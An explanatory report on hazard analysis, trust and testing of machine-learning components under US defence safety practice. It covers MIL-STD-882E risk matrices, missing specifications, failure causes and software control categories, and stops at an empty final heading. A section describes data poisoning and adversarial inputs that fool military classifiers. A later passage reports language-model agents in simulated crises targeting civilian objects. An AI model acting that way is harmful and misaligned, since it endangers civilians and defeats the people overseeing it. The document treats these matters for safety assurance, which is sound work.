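# Hazard analysis, trust analysis and testing of machine-learning systems in defence acquisition

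## Why are learned components hard to fit into defence safety practice?

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies how a system could injure people or destroy property, reduces each risk, and refers the remaining risk to someone with the authority to accept it. Defence ministries apply it to aircraft, munitions and vehicles, and to the software that runs them. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It might pick out people in a camera image, or steer a robot over the last stretch to its destination. Before a defence programme can field it, engineers have to find its hazards and reduce the risks, as they would for a hydraulic pump. But much of the established practice relies on checking a part's behaviour against a written specification, and nobody has written a complete one for a learned component.

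### Acquisition programmes and their tests

Acquisition is the military word for buying weapons and other equipment. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines an acquisition programme as a directed, funded effort that provides a new, improved or continuing system or service in response to an approved need. A government programme manager runs it and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Since a reorganisation in November 2025, that manager reports directly to a portfolio acquisition executive, as Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, describes. (Recent documents may carry either of two names for the department. An executive order of September 2025 gave it the secondary designation "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).)

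The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that planned spending on the costliest US weapon programmes is over $2.4 trillion and that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

Testing continues through much of that time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) separates developmental testing, in which contractors and government testers try out the design and report the results to its engineers, from operational testing, in which government testers find out whether the system is effective and suitable under realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes before initial production or deployment. Operational testing comes before full-rate production and traditionally uses units from a small first batch, called low-rate initial production. U.S. law (*10 U.S.C. § 4171*) bars a major weapon programme from going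 beyond low-rate production until testers have completed the initial operational test. Live-fire testing, a third activity, measures how well a system configured for combat survives attack and how lethal it is. Department policy also encourages developmental and operational testers to share plans and data, so that they can find faults while a fix is still cheap.

The November 2025 reform directs the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had not assessed those changes when it reported a month later.

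### The eight steps of MIL-STD-882E

The safety process has to begin well before testing, because tests expose people to equipment whose hazards engineers are still working on. MIL-STD-882E divides that process into eight steps, which a programme may repeat as the design changes. The current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is Change 1 to the 2012 text. A further revision may follow, because a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, according to a 2024 briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

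1. Document the approach. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply and who will accept risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log that holds every hazard with its ratings, mitigations, evidence and acceptances.
2. Identify hazards. Analysts work through the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the environment, and they draw on accident records from similar systems.
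3. Assess risk. They give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, and the pair determines a risk level.
4. Identify mitigations. The team lists possible measures and estimates what each would achieve. Designing the hazard out comes first in the order of preference, and signs, procedures and training come last.
5. Reduce risk. The team weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, then builds in the measures it has chosen.
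6. Verify and validate the reduction. Engineers show by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that each measure is in place and that it works.
7. Accept the risk. The appropriate authority accepts what remains before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must formally concur. One system may need several acceptances, because a test event and a fielding can involve different configurations and different people.
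8. Manage risk through life. After fielding, the programme office keeps the log current as the software, users and missions change, and it sends any new or increased risk back for acceptance.

The third step uses two scales. On the severity scale, a mishap falls into a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria. The standard has a parallel scale for environmental damage.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
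|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Under $100,000 |

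Probability has five working levels. The numbers below are examples from an appendix. A programme that uses numbers has to state what they are measured over, such as the life of one item, flight hours or missile firings. The last four columns give the resulting risk level.

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
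| Probable (B) | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Under 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

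In an invented example without machine learning, hydraulic pressure holds up the heavy rear ramp of an armoured vehicle. The hazard is a worn hose that could burst while someone stands underneath. The mishap is the ramp falling and killing that person, so the severity is Catastrophic. Records from an older vehicle with the same ramp show four such accidents in 1,000 vehicle lifetimes. The probability is therefore 4 × 10⁻³ per vehicle life, which is Occasional, so the hazard gets the code 1C and a High risk level.

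The designers now add a mechanical latch that catches the ramp when pressure drops. If tests show that the latch fails once in 100 drops, and if its failures are independent of the hose's, the probability falls to 4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is rated Remote. A falling ramp would still kill, so the severity is unchanged and the new code is 1D, a Serious risk, which the authority can accept only with the users' concurrence. The scale is coarse: a latch that failed one time in five would bring the probability to 8 × 10⁻⁴ and get the same rating.

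The ramp was easy to rate because everyone agreed that it should stay up and somebody had counted how often similar ramps had failed. Ordinary software lacks such a count. The probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, in the words of the Department of Defense standard, and historical data cannot supply it. A programme therefore sets the amount of analysis and testing for software (the level of rigor) from the severity of the possible mishap and the degree of control that the software has. Learned software also lacks much of the agreed account of what the function should do.

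### Where the specification of a learned function lies

Consider a neural network that has to tell tanks from trucks in photographs. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers collect photographs, and people label each one "tank" or "truck". A loss function then scores how far the network's answer lies from the label, and a training program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to bring the average score down. Written out, it searches for the weights θ that minimise

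(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of n photographs, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's answer and L is the loss. When the average stops falling, the developers freeze the weights and try the network on photographs that they had held back. At no point has anyone written down what a tank looks like. Whatever the network treats as a tank follows from the photographs, the labels and the loss, along with the design of the network itself, so the data and the training objective are the nearest thing it has to a specification.

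In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" They define verification as comparing the real system's behaviour with its specification, and validation as establishing that the specification captures what stakeholders want. A specification can give the right output for each input or the rules by which the program must compute. A learned function has neither for cases outside its data set, which are the ones that matter most.

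A loss function is explicit, but as Kroll and Berzins note, it requires only that behaviour score well on it and does not specify what the system will do in a given situation. Two networks could reach the same average loss on a set of tank photographs and disagree about a tank under a camouflage net, and the loss function would not determine which was right.

A programme can also set a requirement for a component's external behaviour, for example that a detector must find 99 per cent of people within 50 metres in daylight. Testers can check this specification, but it limits how many people the detector may miss without specifying which ones, and what counts as a "person" still depends on how somebody labelled the images. So the argument is best read as a claim that a full specification is missing. It does not show that verification is hopeless, and Kroll and Berzins describe a partial remedy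 in which designers put bounds around the learned behaviour and show that anything inside them is safe. However, such bounds rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

Kroll and Berzins compare data-driven systems with older AI. An expert system for diagnosing engine faults, for example, might take its rules from maintenance manuals and fault trees. A reviewer can check the written rules one by one, but the assumptions behind them are harder to examine because the rules don't state them. Kroll and Berzins find that data-driven systems are harder to verify but that some of the work of validation is easier, since reviewers can examine directly how the developers measured, sampled and labelled. This gives a safety team a reason to work on the data early, while there is still time to collect different data.

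### What code review and code coverage miss

Conventional software safety relies on reading the code and measuring how thoroughly tests exercise it. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) name code review and Modified Condition/Decision Coverage, a measure that requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own. For example, suppose a program releases a payload only if the arming switch is on, the area is clear and the operator is holding the trigger. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, but four tests meet the requirement: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. If those tests pass and a reviewer has read the line of code, it is unlikely to behave unexpectedly.

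The code that runs a trained network contains hardly any decisions of this sort. It multiplies and adds in a fixed order, and much the same lines run whether the picture shows a tank, a truck or a cow, so a handful of images can exercise nearly all of it. The network distinguishes tanks from trucks through its weights, and a reviewer can't see how by reading individual weights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of learned components in systems such as vehicles and medical devices, mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which could have happened even if its code was flawless. Code review is still useful because the software around the network, such as the part that scales the image or passes the answer on, is conventional code and can have the usual bugs.

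Testing a learned component on every possible input is impractical. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some designs, but dismiss it because even small ones would take too much computing time. They conclude that learned functions have an "inherent lack of safety", which seems too strong. Being unable to analyse a function is a reason to withhold confidence in it, but does not show that it is dangerous, and the system around it may catch its errors.

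Researchers can prove, for some neural networks, that small changes to the pixels of an image will not change the network's answer. In 2025, however, the National Academies judged these methods to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models in scale, with benchmarks built on small image sets. The proofs also cover the wrong kind of change for most safety purposes, since fog or snow is not a small adjustment to each pixel. Verification therefore relies on testing, which places more responsibility on whoever chooses the test data.

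### How the two professions treat data

Safety engineers and machine-learning developers approach training data differently. In traditional design, each component has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that a set of training examples takes the place of that specification for a learned component. In the dominant machine-learning practice, developers assume that the data already exist and look for the model that performs best on them, usually as measured by accuracy. A safety engineer would first specify which conditions the data must cover, how much they must vary and how good the labels must be. A separate verification team would set its own requirements and collect its own data, so that the training and test data do not share one group's blind spots.

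The specification of a learned component is incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between known examples will get a response between theirs. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

The two groups also count errors differently. Training normally minimises the average loss over the whole data set. If 100 of 10,000 road images show a person lying in the road, a model that misses all 100 and gets everything else right is 99 per cent accurate. A safety engineer would judge that it fails completely in the one scenario where the severity is Catastrophic. The National Academies propose to break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, set a separate error target for each according to the harm at stake, and gather training data to meet those targets. This would set no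 target for a scenario that nobody thought of. The National Academies call the approach promising, but it is still more a proposal than a settled method.

Inputs can also change over time, whereas much of machine-learning theory assumes that their distribution stays the same in training and in use. Kroll and Berzins expect a system's picture of the world to become less accurate when a long interval separates the setting of requirements from delivery. Major defence programmes average more than 12 years, so a data set can become outdated before the first unit reaches its users.

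The National Academies conclude that today's learned components do not meet the standards for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee that a component will perform equally well everywhere it is meant to operate. They recommend a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning and safety engineering. They also find that a component that must recognise unfamiliar objects, or notice that it has left its operating envelope, depends on its developers having anticipated how the unfamiliar will differ from the familiar, which nobody can check before deployment. This is a particular problem for MIL-STD-882E, which requires someone to sign for a risk before exposure to it, because that person must also accept the developers' unchecked assumption.

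### Safety, reliability, trustworthiness, trust and assurance

People who argue over such a signature tend to use five words interchangeably. MIL-STD-882E defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or environmental harm. Reliability is a system's ability to do its stated job for a stated time under stated conditions. The tank classifier could be reliable at a job it should never have been given. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on a system for a stated purpose. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system, whether or not that is justified, and it is calibrated when the reliance matches what the system can do. Kroll and Berzins define assurance as a sceptical expert's belief that a stated property will hold under assumed operating conditions. An assurance case is the written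 argument that has to convince that expert.

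## How can a machine-learning component lead to a mishap?

A wrong output from a learned component causes harm only if a machine or a person acts on it. Suppose the tank classifier labels a school bus as a tank. If the classifier selects targets for a weapon that fires without a human check, the weapon may kill the passengers. The same error in a system that sorts old photographs would waste a minute of an analyst's time. MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and only the weapon system contains such a condition. Analysts therefore treat the misclassification as a cause and write the hazard as the condition it creates in a particular system, such as "the weapon has locked on to a civilian vehicle".

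Devoid and Middendorf (2024), two engineers at a safety contractor, call such a cause a "hazard source" in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*. They compare it to a coding error, which becomes dangerous only through the command the software then sends. A component can also contribute to a mishap without making any error. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) points out that safety concerns include the harm a system may do while meeting its specification. For example, a delivery robot required to take the shortest route could do so and run over someone asleep in its path. Khlaaf's paper is dated March 2023 but appeared on a preprint server only in June 2026.

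Kroll and Berzins classify the causes of mishaps. Some come from the data, some from how people work with the machine, and some from enemy interference with either.

### Errors of measurement and generalisation

People choose how to take the measurements that make up training data, and an error in those measurements can lead to a mishap. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, imagine a weapon that uses radar images to recognise a turn point on its route. The label gives the point's elevation as 1,500 feet when it should be 1,500 metres. The ground is therefore more than a kilometre higher than the elevation in the weapon's data, and the weapon may fly into it. Nagy and Miller count the consequence as a failed attack, but a safety analyst would also consider the risk to people living where the weapon crashes.

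A model can also rely on the background of an image, as the bear-and-dog classifier did with snow. Kroll and Berzins retell a story, probably apocryphal, about a system built to distinguish Soviet tanks from others. Most of the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken at night, so the system could score well by detecting darkness. In a night battle, such a system would label friendly tanks as hostile, and a gun crew that trusted it would fire on its own side.

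Machine-learning models generalise, which means they apply learned patterns to cases outside their training data. A classifier with ten categories normally gives one of ten answers, even for an object that belongs to none of them. If an enemy fields a new missile carrier that looks most like a fuel truck, the commander of a convoy approaching it sees "fuel truck" on the screen. Developers can add a category for unknown objects, but Kroll and Berzins note that it is hard to bound how well a model will use it. To correct one wrong answer, developers have to retrain the model rather than edit a line of code as they could in ordinary software, and retraining may change the model's answers elsewhere.

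### Averages that hide weak subgroups

Kroll and Berzins describe a system that identifies aircraft parts and mostly sees those from fixed-wing aircraft. With invented numbers, suppose that a depot handles 10,000 parts, of which 9,500 come from fixed-wing aircraft and 500 from helicopters. The model identifies 99 per cent of the fixed-wing parts correctly and gets every helicopter part wrong. Its overall accuracy is

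(9,500 × 0.99 + 500 × 0) / 10,000 = 94.05 per cent.

A programme that asked for 90 per cent would accept this model. The depot might then inspect a rotor component on the schedule for a sturdier fixed-wing part, miss a crack and lose a helicopter with its crew.

Separate error rates for helicopters and aeroplanes would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought to divide the data that way. Data have no natural division into groups, as Kroll and Berzins stress, so people who know the subject need to choose the groups. An analyst who divided the same parts by year of manufacture might find slightly disappointing results for every year and see no cause for alarm.

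Sometimes the group that matters is missing from the data because of the event the analyst wants to prevent. To decide where to add armour during the Second World War, statisticians mapped the damage on British bombers that had returned from missions. Few of these had been hit in the engine housings, because most aircraft hit there had not come back. The armour therefore belonged where the returning aircraft showed least damage. A model trained on the same records without accounting for the missing aircraft would recommend armour in the wrong places.

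### Rare events and false alarms

Periscopes are rare in pictures of the sea. Let p be the share of images that show one, s the detector's sensitivity (the share of periscopes it finds) and f its false alarm rate (the share of empty images on which it raises an alarm). The probability that an alarm is correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The values in this example are also invented: s = 95 per cent, f = 1 per cent and p = 1 in 10,000. Among a million images, 100 show a periscope and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 empty images. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are correct.

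Detecting more periscopes would hardly help, because even perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 0.99 per cent. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,500 empty images. Overall accuracy is no guide either, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99 per cent of images, compared with 99.0 per cent for this one.

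If the detector processed one image a second, the crew would get a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The alarms would probably come in clusters, since a buoy that triggers one may trigger the next fifty. After some days the crew may stop checking the alarms, and the ship may collide with a submarine that the detector had correctly reported. Developers can add simulated periscopes to the training data, but Kroll and Berzins warn that nobody can ensure that the simulated periscopes will resemble those in a future conflict.

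### Drift

A model's performance can also fall while its weights stay the same. One cause is a change in the mix of inputs. If the Navy sends the parts model to a base where helicopters supply 30 per cent of the parts, its accuracy drops to 0.70 × 0.99 = 69.3 per cent. Another cause is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If a militia began to lay mines from ordinary fishing boats, a warship's classifier would still label the boats as harmless, as its training data did, and the ship might follow one into a minefield.

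A system may distort the data used to train its successor. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that recommends maintenance on vehicle engines. Technicians follow the recommendations, the records show that successful repairs involved those steps, and the next version recommends them more strongly. Nobody finds out whether less maintenance would have been enough. Each time mechanics take an engine apart unnecessarily, they also risk reassembling it incorrectly.

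A model that keeps learning in service can suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new training reduces its performance on cases it has not seen for a long time. For example, a collision-warning model that updated itself through months of quiet sailing could perform worse in an emergency. Detecting a decline in performance in service requires correct answers to compare with the model's, and a fielded system rarely has them.

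### Problems between operator and machine

Programmes often count on a person to catch the machine's errors. Kroll and Berzins cite accidents with conventional automation that show how this can fail. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* tried to slow the ship, but had not noticed that the controls for its two propellers were no longer linked, so the ship turned instead. The crew could not recover because they were confused about which console had control, and a tanker struck the destroyer, killing ten people. Misunderstanding what state a machine is in, as the crew did, is called mode confusion.

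Alarm fatigue played a part in a 2009 train collision in Washington that killed nine people. The system had warned dispatchers that it could not detect a train on that stretch of track, but they were receiving about 8,000 such alarms a week. Complacency is another problem, in which people who supervise a machine that nearly always works lose attention and, over time, skill. Kroll and Berzins think that training and experience can reduce mode confusion but not complacency.

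A machine-learning component's error can become a mishap when the operator who must take over is inattentive, out of practice or short of time. For example, a drone's vision software might no longer find a safe landing area and hand control to an operator who has watched uneventful video for three hours, has not landed the aircraft by hand for months and has eight seconds before it reaches a crowd. Asking operators beforehand whether they trusted the software might not have revealed the danger. Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people rated machine advice below human advice but followed the machine advice more often.

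### Poisoned data, supply chains and adversarial inputs

An enemy who can alter the training data can alter the model, which is called data poisoning. For example, an insider might relabel pictures of one type of enemy launcher as ambulances, so that a ship's defences later ignore that launcher. Data poisoning leaves less evidence than a leak because no stolen file turns up anywhere, and in 2022 Kroll and Berzins considered its extent largely unknown. An enemy can also attack through the supply chain, since machine-learning developers build on large collections of other people's code and some of the tools cannot check who is connecting to them.

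Data can also become corrupt without an attacker. Nagy and Miller describe a ship at sea that downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times, and the checks that should reveal a bad copy are lost. The crew concludes that the update worked, and nobody aboard can tell how the weapon will now behave.

In an adversarial attack on the input, the enemy changes the data a model receives without altering the model itself. A small alteration to an image, perhaps one that a person would overlook, can change the model's output. For example, a pattern on the roof of a launcher might cause a drone to classify it as a lorry, and a patrol would then drive into range. Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that all known defences had failed, although one recent advance had improved matters. They add that an attacker who can query a model enough times can extract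 information for designing such inputs, so one captured drone may endanger the rest.

Defence organisations often give these threats to a separate security team. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the surroundings from the system and security as protecting the system from its surroundings, but allows that a threat can be a kind of hazard. The launcher in the last example belongs in both the hazard log and the security file, because the patrol is in danger either way.

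### Why the probability is hard to state

The risk matrix needs a probability for the mishap. For a chain that begins with a wrong output, it is the product of four factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(dangerous situation) × P(model error) × P(nobody corrects it) × P(harm).

A test on held-out images estimates at most the second factor, and only for the mix of images in the test. Devoid and Middendorf warn that even a slight departure from the intended operating domain can considerably change a component's success rate.

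They attribute much of the difficulty to outputs that vary for the same input. Some systems do vary in this way, but a frozen image classifier will usually give the same wrong answer to the same picture every time. Khlaaf's distinction between random and systematic failure fits this case better. Random failures, such as a hydraulic hose wearing out, happen at a rate that engineers can measure over many hoses. Software failures are systematic, which means that each has a definite cause and recurs whenever the conditions for it do. To say how often the classifier will fail, an analyst must know how often it will be shown pictures that it gets wrong, and nobody has a list of those pictures. Khlaaf calls determining such probabilities an open problem.

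Systematic errors also mean that we cannot simply multiply probabilities, as we could for the ramp and its latch. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of images, which is another invented figure. If its errors on five successive images were independent, the chance of missing the person in all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if all the people it misses are wearing white on snow, it will miss the same person in all five images, and the chance stays at about one in a hundred.

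An algorithm's overall error rate doesn't show how likely it is to make a particular kind of error, and specialists can also confuse the two. Nagy and Miller discuss an algorithm that is 90 per cent successful at distinguishing church steeples, hospital towers and missile launchers, and infer a 10 per cent likelihood that it would pick a church or hospital as the target. But the overall rate could be the same whether all of the errors were launchers that the algorithm missed or a large share of the hospitals were misclassified as launchers.

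### A taxonomy for battle-management aids

In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (2021), Cruz, Hoopes and three other master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School studied software that recommends how to respond to air and missile attacks. They sorted failures into four types by where they occur, whereas Kroll and Berzins classify causes by mechanism. The table lists the four types beside the classes above.

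| Failure type | Example | Nearest classes in Kroll and Berzins |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A launcher malfunctions, or a recommendation arrives too late | No close match |
| AI/ML programming | The software labels a hostile threat as harmless | Measurement, generalisation, subgroups, drift |
| Human-machine interaction | An operator rejects a sound recommendation | Complacency, mode confusion, alarm fatigue |
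| Adversarial attack | An enemy hacks the network or manipulates what the software learns | Poisoning, adversarial inputs |

Cruz and colleagues then trace failures through three fictional scenarios. In one, a destroyer has met several drone swarms, all apparently there to watch it. When a smaller swarm approaches, the software does not recognise it as a threat or recommend a response, and the drones attack. The researchers work backwards from the mishap (a successful attack) to the hazard (a misidentified swarm) and then to failure modes such as outdated data on enemy tactics. They also trace the opposite error, in which the ship fires on harmless drones and provokes retaliation.

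Of the nine failure modes in this scenario, eight fall at least partly under "AI/ML programming". That label is too broad to guide a repair, and it is misleading because every line of code could be correct. The types also overlap. For example, an enemy might deliberately send harmless swarms until the software learns to ignore them.

The operational type is more useful because it covers correct answers that still lead to harm. In another scenario, software at a higher headquarters prioritises enemy bombers while the local system deals with incoming cruise missiles. Either choice might be sound, but the airfield is lost if each level assumes that the other is handling the missiles. Six of the seven failure modes in this scenario are operational, and they mostly concern communication. An analysis of the model alone would miss them. The scenarios are thought experiments, so these counts do not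 show how often each failure would occur in service.

Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, separates causes of mishaps that arise during development, such as mislabelled data or the wrong loss function, from those that appear in operation, such as corrupt operational data or a situation too complex for the software. A programme can use this distinction to identify which causes it can still address before fielding.

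### How human and machine depend on each other

Nagy and Miller count 31 root causes and at least 15 weapon functions, from transport to detonation. Pairing each cause with each function makes 465 combinations for the Navy's weapon-safety reviewers to consider. (Their table lists only 13 functions, which would make 403.) To decide where to look, Nagy and Miller adapt interdependence analysis, a method for designing teams of people and machines.

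The analyst divides a job into tasks and lists the capacities each task needs. For every capacity, the analyst rates the machine and the person with a colour: green for able to do it, yellow for able but not perfectly reliable, orange for some ability but not enough, and red for none. The resulting table shows which steps have a second way to succeed and which depend on a single performer. Finally, the analyst asks whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else.

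Nagy and Miller's worked example is a pair of robots that travel by truck to a delivery zone and carry packages to one or two recipients. Most of the system's 15 or so capacities, such as looking up the weather in a database, involve no machine learning, and ordinary procedures are enough for them. The robot does use machine learning to recognise the recipient, through computer vision. The user can check the recipient's identity on a screen and take manual control, so a wrong match need not lead to a wrong delivery. Nagy and Miller add that other systems may not allow such a check, and somebody may then have to accept the risk.

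Human involvement has a partly regulatory purpose. It makes a function less autonomous and therefore less critical, and a critical function requires a code inspection that is impractical for a learned one. A programme could abuse this by putting an approval button on the screen and claiming a lower rating, although the person who presses it has neither the time nor the information to disagree. Kroll and Berzins borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for operators who take the blame when a system they could not really control goes wrong. Nagy and Miller call final approval meaningless if the user lacks the knowledge to judge the algorithm's work.

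There may be no time for a human check. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, conclude that very short warning times may require more automated engagement decisions. The colour ratings are also subjective, and the robot's screen was designed with this kind of analysis in mind. Nagy and Miller say, fairly, that the method does "not completely" solve the problem of evaluating learned components. It identifies where a person might stop an error, but experiments are needed to find out whether people would.

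### What language models add

A language model produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and carry out a series of steps. Armed forces are already adopting agents. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

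Khlaaf's main objection to existing risk assessments of general models is that the models have no defined operating envelope. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than "vehicles" in general. The same language model might summarise reports and draft a fire plan, and each use has different hazards. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. Each hazard entry would record the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem enters, any protected groups affected and the assets at stake. In one sample entry, a language model produces text encoding bias that harms some groups more than others, with a severity of Critical and a likelihood of Occasional. The likelihood is illustrative, as the paper gives no method for determining it.

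Errors in text can be hard to see. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that language models can fail in ways that mask the error, which fits poorly with methods that require engineers to specify failure modes in advance. An operator can see at a glance that a detector has mistakenly drawn its box around a bush. But if a summary falsely states that a house has been empty since March, that sentence looks no different from the rest, and a commander may approve a strike on an occupied house.

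An agent can also build on its own mistakes. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and nothing catches an error, the probability that all 50 steps of a task are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. These numbers are invented, and an agent that checks its work should do better. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, gives this accumulation of errors as a reason to limit how long an agent works unsupervised. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that retains information is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. For example, a false report that it stored on Monday could affect its advice on Friday.

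A model may also recommend something unlawful while all its software works as designed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as agents. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to current systems because newer models have replaced the ones tested, and simulated rates don't measure the probability of a mishap. The spread still suggests that the choice of model is a safety decision. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested language models against the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and also reported critical gaps.

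Agents are also harder to supervise than classifiers, because a classifier answers a question that a person has put to it, while an agent may choose which sources to read and decide what they mean. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) concludes that, if lethal uses require human judgement suited to the context, some language-model agents are therefore unfit for them. The paper accepts that other agents may remain compatible with human control. In Nagy and Miller's terms, the user of an agent may be able to observe its recommendation and direct it to stop, yet be unlikely to predict what it will do next.

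## How does functional hazard analysis decide how much scrutiny a learned function needs?

A warship may run hundreds of software functions, too many for any programme to study in the same depth, so analysts use functional hazard analysis to decide how much scrutiny each one needs. They list what the system does, work out what would happen if each function went wrong, and record how much control the software has over the outcome. Severity and control together determine how much analysis and testing the developers must do. Neither depends on whether a function is learned, so a neural network gets the same rating as hand-written code that does the same job.

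The steps of a functional hazard analysis appear in JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the joint software safety authorities of the US armed services. Analysts first break the system into parts and list each part's functions, including any that the specification doesn't mention, which are often found in commercial components. They then consider four ways a function could go wrong: it doesn't happen, it gives a wrong or partial result, it happens out of sequence, or it happens too early or too late. They identify the consequence of each failure and rate its severity, and the function takes the worst of these ratings. If that is Catastrophic or Critical, the function is safety-critical. Finally, the analysts trace the function to the software modules that carry it out, rate how much control the software has, and write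 requirements to mitigate the failures.

### The five software control categories

The Department of Defense standard defines five categories of control. The examples in the table are invented and concern software that looks for people in the path of a robotic lorry.

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect the error and intervene safely | The empty lorry brakes only if the software sees a person |
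| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | A safety driver can brake, or a screen tells the driver to brake now |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent protection against each defined hazardous condition | The lorry moves only while a driver holds down a pedal, and a radar and a bumper switch can each stop it |
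| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | A map shows where people often cross |
| 5, No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no safety-significant information | A counter records pedestrians for a traffic study |

In category 2 the mishap happens unless something intervenes, whereas in category 3 the software cannot complete the action alone. The second half of the category 2 definition also covers many systems that their developers would call advisory. For example, collision-warning software is semi-autonomous if the crew has to act on a warning at once and a missed warning means a collision, even though the software does not control the rudder.

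### From category to required work

Analysts combine the category with the severity to get the software criticality index, from 1 (most work) to 5 (none).

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigor. The next table takes the analysis and the risk levels from the standard, and the coverage measures from JS-SSA's preferred list of tasks. Statement coverage requires tests that run every line of code. Condition/decision coverage requires tests that make every condition, and every decision built from conditions, true at least once and false at least once.

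| Index | Required analysis | Testing | Code coverage | Risk recorded if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | Statement, condition/decision and modified condition/decision | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Statement and condition/decision | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Statement | Medium |
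| 4 | None | Safety-specific | None | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None | None |

The index is not a risk rating. A function with index 1 may contribute little risk once the developers have done the work. If they leave some of it out, the programme manager must, under the standard, either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the risk in the last column.

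### What index 1 demands of a neural network

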